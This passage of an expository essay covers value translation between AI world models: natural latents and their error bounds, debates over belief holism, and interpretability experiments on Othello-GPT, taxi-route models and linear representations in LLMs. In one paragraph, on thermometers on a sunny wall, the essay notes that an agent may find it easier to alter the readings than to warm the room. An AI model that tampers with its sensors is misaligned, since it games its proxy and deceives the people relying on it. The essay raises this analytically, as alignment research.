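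Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas contain different molecules moving in different ways, but either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks. This is encouraging for translating the goal of de Blanc's agent, which concerned the temperature of a region.

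### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that if one latent Λ mediates between the observables X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. The idea of the proof is that X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information about Λ′, so they share it, and everything they share has to pass through Λ.

The theorem also holds approximately. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives it from standard inequalities, without the diagrams of the original proof. With a separate error for each observable, the bound is

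H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

To see why, suppose you know Λ and are still uncertain about Λ′. Learning X₁ would remove some of that uncertainty and leave at most H(Λ′|X₁). The part removed is information in X₁ about Λ′. If X₂ also has that information, it is part of the mediation error. Otherwise, it is part of H(Λ′|X₂).

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It also mediates, so it determines every other redundant latent and is the largest of them. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same pair of observables, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information and differ only in how they label it.

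The translatability theorem applies this to the two agents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latents, because Bob's latents mediate. The converse is also true. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because once you know X₁, learning X₂ tells you nothing more about it. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Alice's latent must also mediate, since otherwise a constant would qualify as natural.

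Intelligence testing provides an example of how translation can fail without redundancy. Psychologists explain the correlation between two test scores by a hidden factor, such as general ability. Suppose that a person's scores predict 75% of the variance in this factor, and that everything follows a normal distribution. The factor is then the predicted part plus a remainder that can't be predicted from the scores. Alice can use this factor, and Bob can use the predicted part minus the same remainder. Bob's factor has the same statistical relation to the scores as Alice's, so it mediates just as well. But the correlation between the two factors is only 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the same person could be well above average on one and below average on the other.

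Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, notes that this problem remains even when the number of factors is known and the factors cannot be rotated into one another. It is therefore separate from the rotation problem in the previous section. Peeters treats the factor model as a minimal version of today's generative neural networks, since it can be written as a network with one hidden layer.

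### How large the errors are

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Before flipping a coin, Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly. The two medians nearly always agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Given the second batch, the median of the first has an average entropy of 0.058 bits.

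By the theorem, the bias must determine the median to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch gives its own median with no error, so the bound with separate errors is 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

The median is redundant but it is not a natural latent, because it is a very poor mediator. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of information in common, and the median captures less than one of them. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* proposes the bias of a die, "to reasonable precision", as the natural latent over two batches of rolls. For Carol's coin, we can check what precision is reasonable by sorting the share of heads in the first batch into bands of equal width:

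| Latent computed from the first batch | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Share of heads, in 10 bands | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Share of heads, in 100 bands | 2.8 bits | under 0.1 bits |

Wide bands leave out information that the batches share, and narrow bands include chance variation that they don't share. More flips wouldn't remove this trade-off. They make each batch's estimate of the bias more precise, but they also increase the information the batches share, so the best bands become narrower and the total error stays at a little over one bit. The error shrinks slowly as a fraction of the shared information. The coin's bias is a natural latent only if an error of about a bit is acceptable.

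Some pairs of observables have no good natural latent. One example is a fair bit and a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. If the latent is the first bit, it mediates perfectly, but the copy leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. If the latent is a constant, it is perfectly redundant, but the two bits still share 0.531 bits of information that it doesn't explain. Other latents computed from the two bits don't help, because the two redundancy errors of any non-constant latent add up to at least 0.469 bits. Each observable has only 1 bit of entropy, so errors of about half a bit are too large for translation to mean much.

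An exact natural latent requires a quantity that both observables always agree on, and the observables must be independent given that quantity. Some combinations of values must therefore be impossible, such as a plant with a tulip's colour and a sunflower's height. *Natural latents*, a separate online post, treats zero probabilities as essential to the exact case. In the noisy copy, all four combinations of the two bits can occur, so no function of the first bit always equals a function of the second unless both functions are constant.

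The noise doesn't have to vanish, though. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* proves that for any latent computed from both observables, the redundancy errors are no larger than H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). If the copy is wrong 1% of the time, both bounds are 0.08 bits, and the first bit is close to a natural latent. Good natural latents are therefore easy to find when two observables nearly duplicate each other. Cases like the gas, where the observables differ in almost every detail and agree on one thing, are harder and more interesting.

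### Latents that cannot be read off exactly

Researchers also use a weaker form of redundancy. Suppose cold both fogs your bathroom mirror and gives you goose pimples, so that the two nearly always occur together. Once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin. You still don't know the exact temperature, because many temperatures fog a mirror. Temperature is then a "stochastic" natural latent, for which each observable need only provide as much information about the latent as both provide together. A "deterministic" natural latent meets a stricter condition, that each observable determines the latent.

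The strict version gives cleaner translations, but the weak version covers more cases. It would help if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one. In the example, the deterministic latent would be whether it is cold enough for fog, which you can tell from either the mirror or your skin.

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. In August 2026, with help from language models, Lorell produced a new proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The new proof covers any two observables with finitely many values. It shows that if the errors of a stochastic natural latent add up to S bits, some deterministic latent has errors of at most C × S.

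The first proof gave C = 1,771, and later ones lowered it to 96. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with less than one bit of error only if the stochastic errors total less than about a hundredth of a bit. The stochastic errors for the bias of Carol's coin total about 1 bit, so the guaranteed bound is about 96 bits, which is useless when the batches share only 3.9 bits. The ten bands have an error of about 1.4 bits. Numerical searches suggest that the true constant is around 2, and proving that would make the theorem useful for cases like the coin.

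### What this does to the holist's argument

A natural latent is a counterexample to the holist's second step, the claim that a concept on its own has no predictive content. The probabilities of one pair of observables determine the latent up to relabelling, and changing the rest of the theory doesn't affect it as long as those probabilities stay the same.

Suppose the garden from the previous section has two reliable rain gauges. Their readings nearly always agree on whether it rained, and once you know whether it rained, reading one gauge doesn't help you predict the other. Rain is then very nearly a natural latent over the gauges. Resetting the sprinkler's timer could mislead an agent that matched concepts by their average effects on the grass. But the reset doesn't affect the gauges, so an agent that identified rain through them would not be misled.

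Alice's probabilities for the gauges come from Alice's whole model, including beliefs about how gauges work. If someone moved one gauge under the sprinkler, the probabilities would change and rain might stop being natural. *A visual guide to natural latents* makes the same point with tulips. If someone painted them all blue, the old definition of a tulip would no longer fit the data. A holist can fairly conclude that whether a latent is natural depends on the pair of observables and the circumstances, and that we need other beliefs to know which circumstances we are in. But translation only requires the agents to agree on the probabilities, not to have reached them in the same way.

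Wentworth and Lorell show only that certain quantities must be recoverable from all theories that predict the observables perfectly, provided that each theory's latents explain what the observables have in common. They do not show that the evidence singles out one true theory. Alice and Bob can both predict the gauges perfectly and still disagree about what rain is made of or what causes it, and the result does not affect Quine's argument about such theories.

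### One concept in the old model, several in the new

The guarantee is lopsided. Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latents taken together, and it may not correspond to any one of them.

In the garden where it rains on half of all days and the sprinkler runs on half, suppose Alice's latents are rain and the sprinkler, and Bob's are the sprinkler and "odd", which is true when exactly one of rain and the sprinkler occurs. Bob can always work out whether it rained, because it rained exactly when one of his latents is true and the other is false. So rain is a function of Bob's latents, as the theorem requires. But if Bob knows only one of them, the chance of rain is still one half. He needs both, just as he would need the positions of both switches to work out whether the staircase light is on.

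Alice's concept therefore has local content in her model, but its counterpart is spread across Bob's, so concept-by-concept translation cannot match it to a single concept there.

If Bob's latent is also natural over the gauges, it must carry the same information as rain. "Odd" and the sprinkler together don't qualify, because no gauge shows whether the sprinkler ran. This guarantee covers only the latent as a whole. If two weather stations that both record rain and wind replace the gauges, the natural latent has four values, which Alice might store as "rain" and "wind" and Bob as "rain" and "exactly one of rain and wind". The four values match one to one, but neither of Bob's variables corresponds to Alice's "wind". The agents would need another pair of observables that have only wind in common, such as two flags, to separate it out.

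A utility function can still be translated in this case, because it only needs some way to compute whether it rained, and redundancy provides one. Alice has a rule for reading rain off a gauge. Bob's latents give a prediction of what the gauge will show, and applying Alice's rule to that prediction recovers whether it rained, almost without error. This doesn't require finding counterparts for the rest of Alice's concepts first, whereas De Blanc's method has to fit a map between all the states of the two models. So an agent can translate a natural latent without translating its other concepts, even if it can't match that latent with a single new concept.

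Condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, deals with many latents at once, assigning one to each set of observables that have something in common. In a perfect condensation, any one observable in the set determines the latent. Suppose some data points fall into clusters, and the clusters fall into groups. Alice stores the position of each cluster. Bob stores the position of each group and each cluster's offset from its group. Each of Alice's cluster positions is then a function of two of Bob's latents, the cluster's offset and its group's position.

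The agreement theorem for perfect condensations has this form in general. Each latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other, together with the latents for larger sets that contain the same observables. The unit of translation is therefore a concept plus the more general concepts above it, which together are usually much smaller than the whole model. *Research directions in condensation* works through an almost perfect case, in which the latents are the biases of several dice and the observations give information about those biases, and calls for better developed examples.

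### Which concepts qualify

The theorem assumes that the agents agree about the observables it is applied to, but an agent usually changes its world model because the new one predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell allow disagreement about other observables. An agent moving from Newtonian gravity to general relativity could therefore use the theorem for the motion of a thrown ball, which both theories predict almost equally well, but not for motion near a black hole.

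"Almost equally" also needs care, because the paper's error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy but assume that predictions agree exactly. Suppose Alice is certain that two files of 1,000 random bits are identical, while Bob thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the second file is unrelated to the first. The divergence of Bob's predictions from Alice's is only 0.0014 bits. For Alice, the content of the first file is an exact natural latent. Bob can use a latent that records the content if the files match, and otherwise records only that they don't. His latent mediates perfectly, but one time in a thousand it leaves out all 1,000 bits of the first file. Under Bob's probabilities, it therefore leaves an average of about 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's latent, compared with zero under Alice's probabilities.

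The agents also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The division is obvious for two sensors in different places, but less so if the observables are physical states, as with the chunks of gas. A new theory may not describe those states in terms of molecules.

Even within one garden, whether rain is a natural latent depends on which two observations we choose. If we choose the grass and the barometer instead of the gauges, rain mediates perfectly between them, because the sprinkler has no effect on the barometer. If it rains on 30% of days and the sprinkler runs on 20%, the entropy of rain falls from 0.88 bits to 0.65 after observing only the barometer, or to 0.55 after observing only the grass, so rain is far from redundant. Yet rain's effect on the barometer got the highest possible locality score in the previous section. A concept can have perfectly local effects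 and still not be a natural latent, because its effects can be local even when neither observation reliably reveals it.

The theorem gives the conditions under which translation will succeed whatever latents the other agent uses, so it doesn't cover many concepts that might translate well. An actual new model is only one of the possibilities, and it may contain the concept of rain even if Alice couldn't have been certain of that in advance.

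A more serious difficulty is that the observables may share something other than what the agent values. Two thermometers on the same sunny wall both read too high when the sun is out, so their readings share the temperature plus the effect of the sun. An agent that valued a warm room and identified warmth through these readings would end up valuing a warm room or a sunny wall. This is a version of the problem de Blanc saw in defining utility over raw inputs. If you can read a quantity off either observable, you could nearly have defined it in terms of that observable, and an agent may find it easier to alter the readings than the room.

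Adding a different kind of observable, such as how fast butter melts on the table, would distinguish the room from the wall. Redundancy across many different kinds of observable is also harder to fake than a single reading. But someone still has to choose observables whose only common factor is the thing they care about, and neither condition helps with that choice.

Nobody has shown that the things people value are natural latents. Temperature probably is one, and many ordinary physical objects may be too. *A visual guide to natural latents* contrasts the distinction between tulips and sunflowers, which almost anyone would notice after seeing a few plants, with the category of things that were polite in Victorian society. A few examples would not teach you that category unless you already knew the culture. Fairness and well-being seem more like politeness than like tulips. What a person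 says about their well-being and how they behave each provide some evidence of it, but neither is enough to determine it. The guarantee does not cover concepts that lack this redundancy.

### The search for natural latents in trained networks

The theorems don't address how a network stores information. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect networks to represent natural latents. A network that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel should keep the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent. A network that must handle missing or corrupted inputs should track quantities that many inputs reveal, and the natural latent is the largest of those. They also cite interpretable features found in language models, and signs that separately trained networks develop similar representations.

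These are reasons to look for natural latents in trained networks, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published experiment that measures both the mediation error and the redundancy errors of a latent inside one. The August 2025 post suggests searching datasets for stochastic natural latents by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The same test could be run on activations, although estimating mutual information reliably requires a lot of data when each variable has hundreds of dimensions.

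The closest experiment is *In search of natural features*, which reports preliminary results on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, mostly from the sixth layer. It builds on an idea from Stefan Heimersheim and Francisco Ferreira that a network should correct small errors in structure that is meaningful to its computation, but not in incidental structure. This is a reasonable test of what matters to one network. But a network could correct errors in a feature that only one part of its input reveals, which would not be redundant, and a feature could be natural over two observables without the network correcting errors in it.

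A direct test would be easiest where the experimenter knows the true latents and can compute their errors before training starts. One could train several networks on the garden with its two gauges, check whether rain can be recovered from each of them, and count how many store it as one variable and how many store something like "odd". The theorem predicts that rain can be recovered from every network whose latents explain the agreement between the gauges, but it doesn't predict which variables those networks will store.

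## Experiments on small networks trained on known worlds

Researchers have trained small networks on worlds simple enough to write down completely, including a list of facts about animals, a board game, the streets of Manhattan and the orbits of planets. Because they know each world's true structure, they can check whether the network has learned it. The philosophers who ran the earliest experiment thought its result counted against separable beliefs.

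### A network trained on sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would happen to the everyday idea of belief if human memory worked like a neural network. They argued that everyday psychology assumes "propositional modularity", the claim that beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and behaviour. This is different from Fodor's modularity and from causal modularity. Beliefs are discrete if a person can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs play a causal role if there is a fact about which of them led to a conclusion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came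 back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and on the everyday view he may have used only one of them.

Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 adjustable numbers. Each input uses eight bits for an animal and eight for a property. They trained the network on 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B the same way on the same list plus "Fish have eggs".

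Older models of memory had a separate node for each fact, so the new fact would have been one more node. Networks A and B differed in many of their weights, and no particular difference corresponded to the fact about fish eggs. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that such networks store information holistically. Every weight contributes to many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask whether the network used a particular one to reach an answer. They argued that if human memory works like this, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston doesn't, but they left open whether human memory does work like this.

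Differences in weights are weak evidence for this, though. If you swap two of Network A's hidden units along with their connections, 36 of the 73 numbers change places and the outputs stay exactly the same. Two networks trained on identical lists from different random starting weights would also usually have very different weights. Propositions on neither list would have been more informative. Network A gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", although its training included neither. If learning about fish eggs had changed those answers, it would have suggested that the content was entangled, but Ramsey and colleagues do not report Network B's answers.

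### Replies to the argument

Some critics looked for the propositions in the hidden units instead of the weights. When the input is "Dogs have fur", Network A's four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Each proposition produces its own point in a four-dimensional space, and that point could count as the network's representation of it. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep beliefs they aren't using, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time. This is a good answer for lasting beliefs. It matters less for value translation, because a world model's estimate of a room's temperature is a current state, and an activation pattern can represent that.

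Ramsey and colleagues also concede that a network might encode propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to critics to show that one is likely to exist.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that no separate part of such a network represents a single proposition, but denies that this stops the proposition from having effects of its own. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in an organism's development, although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be discrete at the level of psychology even if it is spread over every weight in the network. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered as a counterexample a working network in which one representation can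 be active without activating every other representation on the same units and connections. One response was that the separately acting parts of their network are not truly distributed.

Andy Clark proposed a test that doesn't require finding the belief. A belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails for Clouseau. Even if Clouseau reached his conclusion by thinking about the train, he might still have reached it without his belief about the train, by thinking about the hotel.

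Stich is right that the test can miss a cause. But translation only requires knowing the belief's effects, which an experimenter can find by removing the beliefs in every combination. Removing the train belief removes Clouseau's conclusion only if the hotel belief is also gone. The train belief therefore has an effect that depends on one other belief, much as rain's effect on the grass depends on the sprinkler.

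Sometimes even the vehicle of a concept, the internal pattern that represents it, changes with the context. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes two examples from a book by Clark. Paul Smolensky's network for scenes involving coffee has no single pattern for coffee, because each pattern also reflects the scene. In Jeffrey Elman's network, which predicts the next word in a sequence, every occurrence of a word has its own internal state. An agent that looked for one fixed pattern per concept would fail in these networks. But the content may vary less than the vehicle, since many different patterns for coffee could support the same predictions about it.

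### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to study superposition. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a smaller number of hidden activations h, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a set of learned offsets. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature.

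With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were (how often each was absent). When all five were always present, the network stored the two most important as directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

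Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has a value of 1 and the others are absent, the reading along each neighbouring direction is cos 72°, or 0.31, and along the other two it is cos 144°, or −0.81. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU removes all four false readings. But if two features that aren't neighbours are present, each with a value of 1, their readings are only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. After the offset and ReLU, the network's output is positive for the absent feature and zero for both of the features that are present.

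The locality score used for the garden can measure how much this matters. Suppose that each feature is either fully present or absent, independently of the others, and take the effect of adding one feature on its own reconstructed value:

| Chance that each feature is present | Locality of its effect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.45 |

So interference makes a feature's effect depend on other features, even when the features are independent in the world. This is a mild form of holism that comes from how the network stores features, and it fades as features become rarer. It arises only at the last step, because before the offset and ReLU, adding a feature raises its own reading by exactly 1 whatever else is present. Overlapping directions therefore don't show that concepts lack content of their own, but they could make an agent misread a concept in unusual states where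 many features occur together. Researchers dispute whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons of large models.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as A4 and H6, and had to predict a legal next move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

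On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues ruled out memorisation by retraining the model without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. The retrained model's error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, here whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of activations, was wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the weakness of this evidence. A nonlinear probe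 can do some computing itself, so it may have computed the board state when the model had not.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt. They trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Ramsey and colleagues had thought an unnoticed code unlikely in their own small networks, but this network had one, and probing for the right variables revealed it.

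The two codes differ in the same way as rain and "odd" in the garden. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour depends on two of the model's variables together, like the staircase light. An agent translating a value about black discs into the model's concepts would need both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. "Mine" is also the more local concept for predicting legal moves, because a disc of mine at the end of a row of yours makes a move legal whoever is playing, while a black disc in the same place does so only on Black's turn. Training produced the variable with fewer dependencies in this case.

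A high probe accuracy can be misleading, because some of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that uses where each player has placed discs but ignores all changes of colour. The linear probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so information about placements alone would explain its accuracy. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was right 99% of the time, and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. This is good evidence that the model tracks the changes of colour.

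### Changing one square

Probes show only that the activations contain information about the board. To test whether the model uses that information, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe reported one disc in the opposite colour, but left the list of moves unchanged. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the moves legal on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The model averaged 2.68 errors per position without the change to its activations and 0.12 with it.

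In a second set of 1,000 positions, the altered boards could never occur in legal play, yet the errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never received a game leading to any of these boards, so its predictions could not have been memorized from such games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that producing the right new predictions by changing only the internal state is strong evidence that the model uses that state as a proxy for the board.

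Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler method. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction, which removes a disc, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Both teams had to change several layers. If Li and colleagues changed only one, later layers could partly restore the original disc, so someone who tried only one layer might wrongly conclude that the representation had no effect.

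These experiments come close to what the holist's question requires, because they change one concept while the rest of the board varies from case to case. A disc's effect depends on other squares, but the rules limit which ones. Whether a move is legal depends only on the square itself and the lines extending from it, which contain at most 25 of the other 63 squares. To check whether the model had the same limits, Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with large effects were precisely those that made the move legal, and nearly all the others had smaller effects.

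A second model, trained on about 112,000 championship games, showed a different pattern. Many squares that had nothing to do with legality also had large effects. This makes sense because strong players consider the whole board when choosing a move. It suggests that how local a concept's predictive content is depends partly on what the network has to predict. A square's content is fairly local for predicting which moves are legal, but much less local for predicting which move an expert will choose.

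### When the board explains everything

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, define how much of a network's behaviour a representation has to explain. Let z be the activations at some layer, f₂(z) the network's output, and g(z) the board that a simple probe reads from z. The board is "causally complete" if the output depends on nothing else in z, so that for some function φ,

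f₂(z) = φ(g(z))

A weaker condition, which they call "causal", is that the board determines some aspect of the output. They also call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. In Othello, the colours of the discs meet this condition, but whether a square is occupied does not, because a square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves or is one of the four in the centre.

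Othello-GPT does not seem to predict moves only through its representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the standard account, in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. On that account, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards the moves were sometimes correct first, and more often as the game went on. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. The board still mattered, because changing a disc in the model's representation late in the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see this as a mixture of a world model and brittle heuristics.

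Completeness matters for translation because an agent that matched only the board would miss whatever the shortcuts contribute to its predictions. But completeness concerns the board as a whole, and doesn't make any one square's content local. If you recoded the 64 squares into variables that each mixed several squares, those variables would determine the output just as completely.

### Taxi routes and planets

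In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next turn in routes through Manhattan. They built the turn-by-turn routes from records of taxi rides and represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were possible, the models usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current position. Yet when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it looked little like Manhattan. Some streets had impossible orientations, and others passed over neighbouring streets. When the researchers forced detours, the models' route planning broke down.

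A model can make good predictions with a bad map of its world, as a simple game shows. Players drop discs into seven columns, which hold 1,000 discs each, until all the columns are full. A program that always gives every column the same probability contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model is exactly right about which next steps are possible after every sequence, it is also right about which longer sequences are possible, but being almost always right about the next step doesn't guarantee anything similar.

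Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests that use longer continuations. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different intersections, and the model should identify the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. The taxi models did badly on these tests. Vafa and colleagues also report models for Othello and logic puzzles that perform well on some tasks but are far from capturing the true rules.

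The compression test tests the holist's claim almost directly. Suppose an agent values being at a particular corner. If the routes it considers possible from that corner depend on how it got there, then being at the corner has no stable predictive content, and the agent has nothing definite to match with its new model. A probe could still read the taxi's position from the activations, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the concept has stable predictive content.

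In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and others trained a model on the paths of planets. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new data, on the theory that this reveals which regularities the model relies on. The model predicted orbits very accurately, but when they gave it examples of the forces on planets, its further predictions of force did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The equation that best fitted those predictions was nonsensical.

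I​t is less clear that this result supports holism.

 

Kepler described orbits accurately without any concept of gravitational force, and a network that only has to predict orbits may not need one either. If so, the model lacks the concept, which is a different problem from having it in an entangled form. If an agent valued something about forces, the model would have no concept to translate that value into, even if its other concepts were local. The model might also contain something equivalent to force that the small amount of new data failed to reveal, although the researchers found that models that did better on their test also did better on new tasks that relied on the same underlying structure.

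Nanda and colleagues similarly warn about judging a model by our own variables. Newton's law of gravitation uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron's activation equals that square, we could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The more natural description depends on what the network uses the activation to calculate.

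### Two networks that draw the same picture

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks with practically the same output. Each network draws one picture by taking the coordinates of each point and giving its colour. One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained other networks to draw the same pictures, using gradient descent, the standard training method.

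In the evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth, and changing another could close one eye. In the conventionally trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture without changing any one meaningful part of it. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's representation "fractured", because the network computes one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because a change meant for one part also affects others.

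This is the clearest case of accurate output without separable parts, but it is an unusual one. A single picture of a skull contains no information about whether its mouth can move separately from its eyes, so nothing in the training data favoured the separable version. The experiments also changed weights, which alter how a network computes, rather than activations, which represent the current state of the world. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large networks may have similar problems, but pictures drawn by tiny networks can't establish that.

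Random Othello games, by contrast, contain the discs in a huge variety of combinations, which may be part of the reason Othello-GPT's squares can be changed one at a time. Othello is also an easy case because its rules already divide the board into squares, and because each layer has 512 dimensions for 64 squares, so the model's directions don't have to be crowded together like the corners of the pentagon.

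Othello-GPT refutes the claim that a concept in a learned world model can never have approximately local content. The taxi models show that good predictions don't guarantee such content, so an agent adopting a new model would have to test the concepts it cares about. Vafa and colleagues could run their tests because they had the true map of Manhattan, but an agent replacing its world model would have no such map. The agent could instead check whether histories that lead to the same state in its old model also lead to the same predictions in the new one. That would work only where the old model was accurate, and a failure would not show which model was wrong.

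## Feature directions and learned dictionaries in large models

Researchers studying Othello-GPT know which 64 squares to look for, but they have no such list of concepts for a language model trained on much of the internet, so they start from a guess about the form that concepts take inside it. The usual guess is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

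### Reading a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. By its last layer, a language model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next, and a word's probability depends on how well the two vectors line up:

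P(y | x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, and define it by pairs of words. For gender, the pairs include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". To call gender linear can then mean any of three things:

- The step from γ("king") to γ("queen") points in the same direction as the step from γ("man") to γ("woman"), and so on for the other pairs.
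- A linear probe can read gender. If the next word is one of a pair, a weighted sum of the numbers in λ(x) gives the log-odds that it is the female one (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities), up to a scale for each pair.
- Adding a fixed vector to λ(x) makes the female word more likely and leaves alone every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French.

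"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proves that a concept's direction in a model's output space also works as a probe for that concept, and that a related vector can steer the model. The probe and the steering vector generally differ, and coincide only under an inner product that makes independently varying concepts orthogonal.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts lined up much better than random pairs, the exception being the relation between a thing and its parts. The most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king", but steering the model with enough of the gender vector made it "queen" and pushed "king" out of the top five. In a related test, the same vector did not change the odds of "King" against "king". A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large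 Language Models*, extended the approach to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal, and tested more than 900 of them.

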